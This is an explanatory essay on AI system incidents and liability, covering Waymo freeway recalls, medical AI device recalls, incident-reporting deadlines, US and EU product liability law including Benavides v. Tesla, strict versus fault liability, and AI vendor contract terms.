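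On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished installing a fix for that fault on 6 November.

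### A rare condition that the fix did not cure

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed lanes in the autumn, and its overall injury record is still much better than human drivers'. But construction workers stand within a few metres of these lanes, and a single car entering one at freeway speed could kill several of them.

The June software may have made entries less frequent, or it may have had little effect. Telling which requires knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly, as well as how many they entered. By the 3/n rule, showing that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take 3,000 encounters in a row without an entry. If the fleet met 30 closures a night, that would take 100 nights, roughly the time from the June restart to the beginning of October. Miles driven on open freeway do not count towards the 3,000.

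Closures also vary widely in cone spacing, lighting and sign position. Replaying the April and May incidents can show that new software handles those closures, but it is weaker evidence that the software will handle the next one. Waymo reported software updates in its filings but did not specify whether engineers retrained a model, so the case does not clearly test retraining. Waymo recognised the problem, found plausible causes and updated its whole fleet, but these steps did not remove the problem.

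Taking the cars off freeways worked at once because they need only a map to follow that limit. Waymo used the same approach for floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. That day, Waymo began restricting where and when its cars could drive, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

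Restrictions like these deny passengers the faster route, but they give the company time to collect evidence. The company could return to freeways cautiously, starting with a few routes in daytime, when fewer lanes close for construction, and suspending the service again if any car enters a closure. Test drivers could record how the software handles closures at night before any car encounters one without a human at the wheel.

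### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices suggest that many faults appear soon after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, mostly for wrong diagnoses or measurements, or for functions that were slow or stopped working. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial, and recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

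This is a correlation, and other differences between the devices may explain part of it. Listed companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls, perhaps because more hospitals use their products, so more people can notice a fault. A recall may also concern an ordinary software bug, and it often means that a device is corrected rather than withdrawn from use. Still, the timing is consistent with the first year of use revealing some faults that a trial would have found, but in patients who did not agree to take part in one.

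A device with no recalls may still be unsafe, because the reporting system misses many model failures. The FDA's public database of adverse events, MAUDE, depends on someone noticing a failure and connecting it to the device. A nurse will notice if a pump stops, but when a model misses a tumour, the doctor may attribute the miss to a difficult scan. No single doctor would notice the miss rate rising from 2 to 4 percent, and nobody would have a particular event to report.

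MAUDE also doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, so researchers can't calculate failure rates from its reports. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues studied its records on AI devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) and concluded that MAUDE is inadequate for assessing the devices' safety. A hospital that wants to know whether its model has deteriorated will have to measure the model's performance itself.

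### Who must report, and how fast

Several laws require companies to tell a regulator about harm. The main deadlines are:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles, to NHTSA | Serious crashes, such as those with a death, a hospital visit or an injured pedestrian | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage |
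| US vehicle defect rules | Manufacturer, to NHTSA | A safety defect | 5 working days after deciding that it exists |
| US medical device reports | Manufacturer, to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US medical device reports | Hospital, to the manufacturer and, for deaths, also the FDA | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
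| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider, to the national market surveillance authority | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The crash-reporting deadline comes from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. The order applies if the automated system was engaged within the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting by having the software hand over control just before impact. A crash report can lead to quick action. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a crash report led NHTSA to open an investigation that month (NHTSA notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

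But the order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require a report when a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. NHTSA learned of the freeway entries through the defect rules, which apply only once the manufacturer decides that its vehicle has a defect. Medical device rules are better because they cover malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone. Regulators could do the same for vehicles by requiring reports of certain near misses, such as entering an active work zone or passing a stopped school bus.

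The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will have little effect until the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, from December 2027 at the earliest. For medical devices, the duty will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already requires reports of injuries. Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. A provider that wants to install a fix immediately should therefore notify them first and keep a copy of the old version with its logs.

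### Who can order a stop

The operator can usually stop a system fastest, since it needs no legal finding. The California DMV can restrict or suspend a permit, and it suspended Cruise's after the October 2023 crash. Its new rules also require driverless cars to leave an emergency area and stay out until the incident is over (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). NHTSA can order a recall, but only after an investigation that may take many months, so most recalls are voluntary. The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft type.

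EU market surveillance authorities can require a provider to correct or withdraw a high-risk system. Article 26 of the AI Act also obliges deployers to suspend their use of such a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. So a hospital could not defend continuing to use a dangerous model by saying the supplier had not recalled it.

Operators have reason to hesitate before stopping a service, because stopping costs money and annoys customers. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow trips before Waymo's cars could use freeways. A good overall record also makes each failure look like an exception, and Waymo called the recent freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". Comparisons with human drivers can have the same effect. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's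 safety board considered how often human drivers pass stopped buses illegally. That comparison helps in judging the size of the risk, but a fault that engineers have already traced still needs fixing.

Stopping a system can also cause harm. If a hospital switches off a model that detects sepsis, staff who have come to rely on it may miss cases they once would have caught. If a driverless taxi service stops, passengers may travel with human drivers, who have more crashes. The operator should therefore stop only as much of the service as is needed to remove the danger. Waymo, for example, stopped driving on freeways but continued on city streets.

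Waymo has sometimes responded quickly. It suspended freeway service within a day of the seven entries into closures in May, and restricted driving near floods on the day of the flood incident. In the autumn, however, it tried another software update after eight incidents and kept driving on freeways until the regulator intervened. If Waymo had set a rule in June that any further entry into a closure would suspend freeway service, it would have suspended service after the first of the eight. Such a rule works only if the staff on duty have the authority to apply it, including at night, without first reaching a director whose budget depends on the service.

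## Who is liable when a known weakness causes harm

If an operator stops a dangerous system too late and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. The hardest cases with machine learning involve a weakness that the maker knew about. One question is whether a product is defective if nobody knew how to remove the weakness.

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign at a rural junction. A car's driver-assistance system misreads it as a speed limit sign, and the car drives on and kills a cyclist. Nobody finds the person who placed the stickers, so the cyclist's family sues the carmaker. The company had known for years that stickers could cause this error, but no engineer could have built a model that reads every altered sign correctly.

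The family could claim negligence, for which it must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In many places it could also rely on strict product liability, which requires compensation regardless of fault, but it would still have to show that the product was defective. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, such as a car with a cracked brake disc, and a design defect if the design itself is unacceptably dangerous. Every car that runs the same model has the same weakness, so the family would have to show a design defect.

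### How US courts judge a design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts use two main tests for design defects. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out both as they apply in Florida. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

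California has similar tests, and a claimant needs to satisfy only one of them, according to Daily Journal's *Autonomous vehicles* (2023). The consumer expectations test looks easier for the cyclist's family, because most people expect a car to obey a stop sign even if the sign has stickers on it. But courts may refuse to apply this test to complex technology. In the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a toddler climbed into a Tesla with the key fob inside and started it, and the car hit his mother. She relied only on the consumer expectations test and lost. According to a summary by Notice Registry, the court held that the test did not apply, because ordinary consumers could not form safety expectations about such an unusual event in such a complex car.

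A carmaker would probably make the same argument about stickers and neural networks. The family's case is simpler than Harcourt's, since everyone knows what a stop sign is for, but relying on this test alone would be unwise.

Under the risk-utility test, the result depends on which alternative design the family proposes.

| Alternative design | Could the company have used it? | Value to the family's case |
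|---|---|---|
| A model that reads every altered sign | No | None |
| A map of stop signs that makes the car slow down whatever the camera reports | Yes, where the map is accurate | High |
| Software that disables the feature away from motorways | Yes | High, because motorways have no stop signs |

The safer design may therefore be a narrower use of the same model. This matters when nobody can fix a weakness, because the defence that no better model existed rebuts only the first proposal in the table.

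The family would still have to show that the restriction was reasonable. Suppose that 100,000 cars have the feature, and that disabling it away from motorways would cost each owner $30 a year in lost convenience, or $3 million a year altogether. If the jury values each life at $10 million, the restriction is clearly worthwhile if it prevents two deaths a year from altered signs ($20 million of harm), but not if it prevents one every ten years ($1 million of harm a year). Juries rarely calculate this formally, but whether the restriction is reasonable depends heavily on the frequency of attacks, which nobody can estimate reliably.

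The company might also blame the person who placed the stickers. In US law, a stranger's crime can relieve a manufacturer of liability if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Researchers have published attacks on road signs for years, so a carmaker would find it difficult to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

### Products that nobody can make safe

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, has a special rule for "unavoidably unsafe" products. Under comment k to section 402A, such a product is not defective if its benefits justify the risk, the maker prepares it properly and it comes with an adequate warning. The best-known example is the rabies vaccine of that time, which could have serious side effects but protected people from a disease that is almost always fatal.

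Comment k would probably not protect the carmaker, although it seems to describe machine learning well. Courts have mostly applied it to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. The danger at the junction is also easier to avoid than a vaccine's side effects, because the carmaker could limit the feature to motorways and the car would still be useful. The cyclist also neither chose the feature nor gained anything from it.

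The case for applying comment k is stronger for a model that checks head scans for bleeding, because the patients who bear the risk also receive the benefit, and the supplier can warn the doctors who use it. But comment k protects only against strict liability, so a supplier that left out a cheap safeguard could still be negligent.

A few designs may be defective even if no alternative exists. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) normally requires a reasonable alternative design, but it makes an exception for products that are of very little use and carry a high risk of injury, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets. Courts seldom rely on this exception, but it might apply to a feature that gave drivers a little convenience and regularly killed people.

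### What a warning can do

Manufacturers must also warn users of dangers they would not otherwise know about. In Florida, a claimant has to show that an inadequate warning caused the injury. Most drivers don't know that a few stickers can fool a camera, so the carmaker should warn them.

A warning that "the system may misread altered signs" would do little good, because a driver could act on it only by checking every sign, which may defeat the purpose of the feature. A warning that the feature is unsafe at junctions would be more useful. Neither warning would reach a cyclist the car might hit. The *Restatement (Third)* does not treat a warning as a substitute for a reasonable safer design, so if software could disable the feature near junctions, a warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough.

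### *Benavides v. Tesla*

One American jury has already accepted the argument for a narrower use. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and kept a safe distance from the car ahead, but McGee was supposed to watch the road. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode a limit of 45 mph. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it and went through a stop sign at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

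Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn McGee about them. Tesla stated in the manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it let drivers turn the feature on elsewhere.

The claimants argued that this was a design defect. They pointed out that Cadillac already restricted its Super Cruise system to approved roads, and that in 2017 the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. They also criticised Tesla's driver monitoring. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on.

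Tesla replied that industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use such features, and that McGee had admitted he was responsible for driving safely. Judge Beth Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to decide that both McGee and Tesla had substantially contributed to the crash.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee had already settled with the claimants, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts awarded against the company:

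| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The compensation is Tesla's 33 percent share of losses that the jury put at $129 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish a company and deter others. Marquette University Law School notes that jurors heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, and evidence about earlier crashes and the company's exaggerated claims for Autopilot. The case was also unusual because the victims were bystanders. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, he would have recovered nothing in most states because he was 67 percent at fault.

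Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is still pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as reported in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million.

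The best case for Tesla's side is in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups. The groups cite a Florida statute that requires courts to judge a product by the technology available when it was made. In 2019, they say, it was not standard to restrict such systems to certain roads, monitor drivers with cameras or brake automatically for hazards outside the lane. Such braking could also make a car stop for things that aren't there and be hit from behind. The groups fear that if a company can be punished for including one safety feature but not others, companies will leave out the first one too.

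These arguments are good for braking, where Tesla faced a trade-off. They are weaker for restricting where drivers could use the feature. Tesla's manual said the feature was not intended for that kind of road, another carmaker already had the restriction, and turning the feature off there would not have required a better model.

An argument similar to the one in *Benavides* would apply to any company that knows where its model is unreliable and can prevent people from using it there. *Benavides* does not show how a jury would treat a case in which the detector was fooled, because this car had detected the obstacles.

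### Europe's new product liability law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old law still covers earlier products, so courts will apply both for many years.

Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately, unless it is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person does not have to prove fault, but must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning and any cybersecurity requirements. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider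 any failure to do so. That would help someone hit by a car after an attacker had defeated its automatic emergency brake.

Several of the directive's rules would help the cyclist's family:

| Rule | Effect in the stop sign case |
|---|---|
| If a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence | The carmaker may have to hand over its own attack tests |
| The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage | A missing test report could decide the case |
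| The court presumes a defect or a causal link if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | The family does not have to explain how the neural network reached its answer |
| A third party's contribution does not reduce the liability for a defective product | The carmaker must pay in full even though someone else placed the stickers |
| A contract cannot limit liability to the injured person | Terms of sale do not protect the carmaker |

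The carmaker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because the jury blamed McGee for the rest. Under the directive's rule on third parties, the maker of a defective car could owe bystanders the full compensation, although the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The presumption about safety rules will also connect product liability to the AI Act. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, a claimant who shows that a medical device breached the Act's robustness requirements may not need to prove separately that the device was defective. But a weakness in the model alone would not necessarily be a breach.

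A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. No update can make a camera model immune to attack, but an update can restrict where the car uses it. A carmaker that learned of a new attack on road signs might therefore be liable if it did not send an update to stop the car using the model at junctions.

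Only people can claim under the directive, so companies cannot use it to recover their own losses. It covers death, injury, loss of private data and damage to property, except property used only for work. If a robot wrecks a factory's production line, the factory's owner has to rely on its contract or national law. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

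EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Legal 500's undated guide *Germany Product Liability* describes a German act that was still a draft. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there will face difficulty, because an injured person generally cannot sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone. Courts would have to apply the existing national law, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the new rules. A company that sells in several EU countries should therefore check the law in each one.

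### Why "nobody could have known" is a weak defence

Under the directive's development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This includes knowledge that emerges while the product is still under the manufacturer's control, so a carmaker that can still send updates has to keep up with new research after the sale.

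A company might admit that stickers can fool cameras in general but argue that nobody could have predicted the effect of a particular pattern on a particular version of its model. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about airbags in 2009, in a judgment reprinted in DGUV's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009).

In April 2003, two side airbags in a BMW went off without a crash. The driver said they went off as he drove through a pothole or onto the unpaved verge, and that they injured an artery in his neck and led to a stroke. An expert told the court that strong blows to the underside of the car had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. The sensors had responded to these vibrations as designed.

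BMW had known about the problem in an earlier version of the software. In May 1999 it recalled the cars with that version and changed their software. It later fitted new models with another version that it thought had solved the problem. The lower courts dismissed the driver's claim, partly because BMW did not know that the danger remained.

The Federal Court disagreed. It held that the development risk defence depends on whether anyone could have known of the general risk that comes with the chosen design, not the exact fault in one product. If that knowledge was available, it does not matter whether the manufacturer had it. BMW knew that side airbags with electronic sensors could go off by mistake, and wrongly believing that it had fixed this danger was not enough for the defence.

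A carmaker that relied on adversarial training would be in much the same position. The general weakness has been public knowledge since 2013, so the company could not use the defence by claiming it thought its latest version was immune. The German judgment applied the old law, but the wording of the defence in the new directive is similar.

In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau goes further and argues that legislators should abolish the defence for products containing AI, or that courts should interpret it very narrowly. The directive allows EU countries to exclude the defence, within limits. For known weaknesses, courts can reach much the same result under existing law by looking at the general risk, as the German court did. The defence would still help a company facing a truly new kind of failure.

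### Losing the defence is not losing the case

A company that cannot use the development risk defence may still win if its product was not defective. The Federal Court set out how to decide this for a danger that engineers cannot remove. Applied to the stop sign, its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Could the company have used a safer design that was ready for mass production and reasonable in cost? The court said that industry custom is not a sufficient standard, but that a manufacturer does not have to use ideas that are still on the drawing board or being tested.
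2. If not, did the benefits justify selling the product at all, given how likely and how serious the harm was?
3. If so, did the company warn users about dangers they would not already know?

The court did not decide whether BMW was liable. It sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined these questions, including whether BMW could have added ultrasonic sensors around the car to confirm that something had hit it. The second question matters for machine learning because a company that shows no better model exists must still justify using the one it has.

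Other courts have disagreed about how much it matters that a danger was unavoidable. In a British case described in *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products*, 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that transfusions could pass on a form of hepatitis whose virus was not identified until 1988. Britain did not screen donated blood for it until September 1991. In 2001 the High Court found the blood defective. It held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood and that the development risk defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can detect the infection in a particular bag.

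If a court took the same view of the stop sign, the family would have a strong case, since most road users have neither heard of this weakness nor accepted it. Later English judgments on hip implants have been more favourable to manufacturers and allowed courts to consider whether a risk was avoidable. German courts can also reject claims over known risks. *(Medizin-)Produkthaftung zwischen traditionellem und extensivem Produktfehlerbegriff* (Voigt, 2024) discusses a 2023 Federal Court ruling that a manufacturer was not liable for the risk that its hip implant would break.

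### Who answers for a self-driving car

Even a good claim can take years if the injured person must prove that a neural network was defective before receiving compensation. Britain and Germany make compensation easier to get for people injured by self-driving cars.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, every authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, such as running a red light. That person is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car gives a proper warning. If no one in the vehicle has this role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A 2018 Act covers compensation and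 generally requires the vehicle's insurer to pay the victim without proof of a defect. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

Under German law, a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, is strictly liable for injuries it causes, whether a human or software is driving. The maximum compensation for deaths and injuries rises from €5 million to €10 million per accident if an automated driving function caused the harm. A person at the wheel is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. A driverless vehicle must have a technical supervisor who can switch it off remotely and is liable only for their own mistakes.

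| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim first | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper, normally through an insurer |
| Must the victim prove a defect? | No | No |
| Who answers for the way the vehicle drives | The authorised self-driving entity | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor, each for their own duties |
| Does the route cover driver assistance? | No, only authorised self-driving vehicles | Yes, keepers are liable for nearly all motor vehicles |

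The difference in the last row would matter to the cyclist's family, because the driver of that car was still in charge. In Germany they could claim from the keeper, who would avoid liability only for force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. Stickers on a sign are unlikely to qualify, since vandals have long damaged road signs. In Britain the family would have to show that the driver was negligent or the car defective.

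### Doctors, hospitals and approved devices

Doctors are usually liable only for negligence, which a court judges by what a competent colleague would have done. Suppose an attacker alters a head scan so that a model reports no bleeding, and the doctor accepts the result without looking at the scan. If the alteration is too small for people to notice, the bleed is still visible, so a competent radiologist would probably have seen it, and a doctor whose role was to read the scan was probably negligent. If the attacker has erased the bleed from the image, any radiologist might have missed it, and the doctor was probably not negligent.

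The standard of care can also change as a model proves reliable. A doctor who ignores a model's correct warning is unlikely to be negligent if few colleagues use the model, but might be once most of them rely on it.

Hospitals have duties of their own. If the supplier requires a radiologist to read every scan within an hour and the hospital does not employ enough radiologists to do so, the hospital is a more suitable defendant than the doctor on duty. In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs to warn only the doctor, not the patient. A clear warning about altered scans therefore shifts much of the responsibility to the doctors and hospitals that receive it.

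American patients may be unable to sue the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law bars most state-law claims about the safety of a device that has received FDA premarket approval. The court reasoned that a jury that found an approved design defective would be imposing requirements different from the FDA's. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's own rules, for instance by selling a device that differed from the approved design.

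Riegel's claim failed because the catheter had full approval. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route do not usually get protection from such claims, because that review concerns equivalence more than safety. The Supreme Court cited figures of about 1,200 hours for a full review and about 20 for a 510(k) review. Nearly all AI devices took the 510(k) route, so very few have this protection at present.

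The rule would matter more if makers of high-risk AI began to seek full approval. A company could disclose to the FDA that an attacker can fool its model, receive approval and then be protected from most claims that the design was defective. It is reasonable for an expert agency to decide once whether the design is acceptable, instead of having juries decide repeatedly. But a patient hurt by the weakness could be left with no one to seek compensation from, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in her dissent.

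### Strict liability or fault

Lawmakers disagree about whether to impose strict liability, which would make companies pay for harm from AI even when they have been careful. When a weakness cannot be fixed, the best argument for strict liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to limit how much and where they use the system. A self-driving car company that is liable only for negligence has a reason to take every reasonable precaution, but after that it has no financial reason to drive fewer miles or avoid difficult places. Limiting use in these ways is often the most effective protection when the model cannot be improved.

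Suppose an operator would make a profit of $8 million a year from a robotaxi service, before paying any damages. It takes every reasonable precaution, but its cars still misread altered signs and make similar errors, causing $10 million of harm a year to bystanders. If the operator is liable only when it is at fault, it pays nothing and runs the service, although the harm exceeds the profit. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $2 million a year, so it would stop the service or move it to safer routes.

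The best argument on the other side is that new technology also brings benefits that its maker isn't paid for. If the same service prevented $6 million of harm from human drivers, society would gain $4 million a year, setting aside any extra benefit to passengers:

8 − 10 + 6 = 4

Strict liability would still make the operator stop, and more people would be hurt as a result. This objection is serious, but it depends on the law treating driverless cars more harshly than the cars they replace. German law avoids much of the problem by making keepers strictly liable for human-driven vehicles too. The $6 million would then make human-driven vehicles more expensive to run, and the safer service more competitive.

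Supporters of fault-based rules also say it is unfair to make a careful company pay for harm it could not prevent. But someone has to bear the loss, and the cyclist's family could not prevent it either. The company chose to use the model, earns money from it and can spread the cost across thousands of customers.

Under strict liability, victims also don't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when the important facts are in the company's files. The new EU directive reduces this problem by giving claimants access to evidence, but disputes about design still involve questions of reasonableness. According to a commentary published by BIICL, a British law institute, only manufacturing defects are subject to truly strict liability in Germany, and liability for design defects is closer to negligence.

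The commentary concerns a German case about a bottle with a hairline crack. According to a translation published by the University of Texas School of Law, the experts said that no inspection system could catch every cracked bottle, yet the Federal Court would not dismiss the claim on that ground. For someone injured by machine learning, the two cases fit together oddly, because a carmaker may avoid paying for a known weakness in every car it sells even though a bottler may have to pay for a rare crack that nobody could detect.

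In 2022 the European Commission proposed another way to help claimants, an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split over the issue in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants AI companies to be liable as the maker of an exploding phone charger would be, and wants the law to cover the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

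The new product liability directive already treats software like a charger, which makes Van Sparrentak's comparison less useful. Her point about testing is better, because the directive covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, so it may not help someone harmed by a system still under test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of parliament see a gap here for European businesses as well as individuals. Kokalari's reply doesn't close this gap, since the AI Act sets duties and fines but does not itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

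Strict liability has the better case for physical injuries to bystanders, provided that the same rule covers the human activity the machine replaces. German traffic rules are a workable model for other settings. Whoever runs the system would pay the injured person first, without a dispute about neural networks, and could then try to recover the money from a manufacturer that left out a reasonable safeguard.

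## How contracts, insurance and immunity shift the cost

The party that a court holds liable often passes the cost to someone else. A hospital may recover part of it from its software supplier, and an insurer may pay on behalf of either. Some defendants pay nothing because the law gives them immunity. These arrangements affect safety as well as fairness, because a company that doesn't pay for the harm a known weakness causes has less reason to guard against it.

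### What AI suppliers promise

A disclaimer denies responsibility for something, such as the accuracy of a model's output. A liability cap sets the most a supplier will pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as the compensation a hospital owes a patient. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, reports how common some of these terms are, using data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts:

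| Term in the contract | AI suppliers | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commitment to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts or report hospitals separately, so the figures are only a rough guide. Liability caps are almost as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI contracts. Warranties differ more, which matters for safety because deployers rely on the documentation to learn what a model can and cannot do.

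Some vendors cap their liability at very low amounts. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms for AI coding tools, quotes an Anthropic clause that limits total liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Hospitals can usually negotiate better terms. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), which covers technology contracts in general, reports a second, usually higher cap for certain claims in just over 6 percent of suppliers' standard forms but over 32 percent of negotiated agreements. These second caps mostly concern data, confidentiality and indemnities, so a hospital would have to ask for one that covers injuries.

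Suppose a hospital pays $80,000 a year for a model that sorts head scans, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The model misses a patient's bleed, and the patient wins $5 million from the hospital. If the supplier was 40 percent at fault, the hospital might otherwise have recovered $2 million from the supplier. With the cap, it recovers $80,000, and the hospital and its insurer bear the remaining $4.92 million.

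An indemnity can close this gap, since a cap generally doesn't limit an indemnity unless the contract says so, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) suggests that developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. That division leaves it unclear who would pay for harm from an adversarial input, because the model gave the wrong answer but the attacker may have got in through the hospital's network. The contract should therefore state who pays for attacks. It should also require the supplier to carry enough insurance, because an indemnity from a start-up with no money is worthless.

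Suppliers can also limit their exposure by excluding certain uses. *Regulating the drafting fiction* describes guidance from Ontario that warns healthcare organisations about suppliers that disclaim use in "high-risk contexts", since healthcare usually is one. An exclusion can protect patients if the software enforces it. But if a supplier sells to hospitals and excludes high-risk use only in the small print, the exclusion shifts the cost away from the supplier without protecting patients.

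### The limits on these clauses

A contract binds only the parties to it, so a liability cap agreed between a hospital and its supplier doesn't stop a patient from suing the supplier for the full amount. The contract may still weaken the patient's case. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a heart-screening program classified a young man with a family history of heart defects as normal, and he died weeks later. Mello and Guha report that the court let the claim against his doctors go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave the doctors final responsibility for decisions.

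Legislation limits how far contracts can shift liability. Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. One business can still agree to reimburse another for such claims, because the victim gets paid either way. In US sales law, a clause that limits damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unfair, but a limit on commercial losses is not. The EU's new product liability directive overrides any contract term that limits what an injured person can claim.

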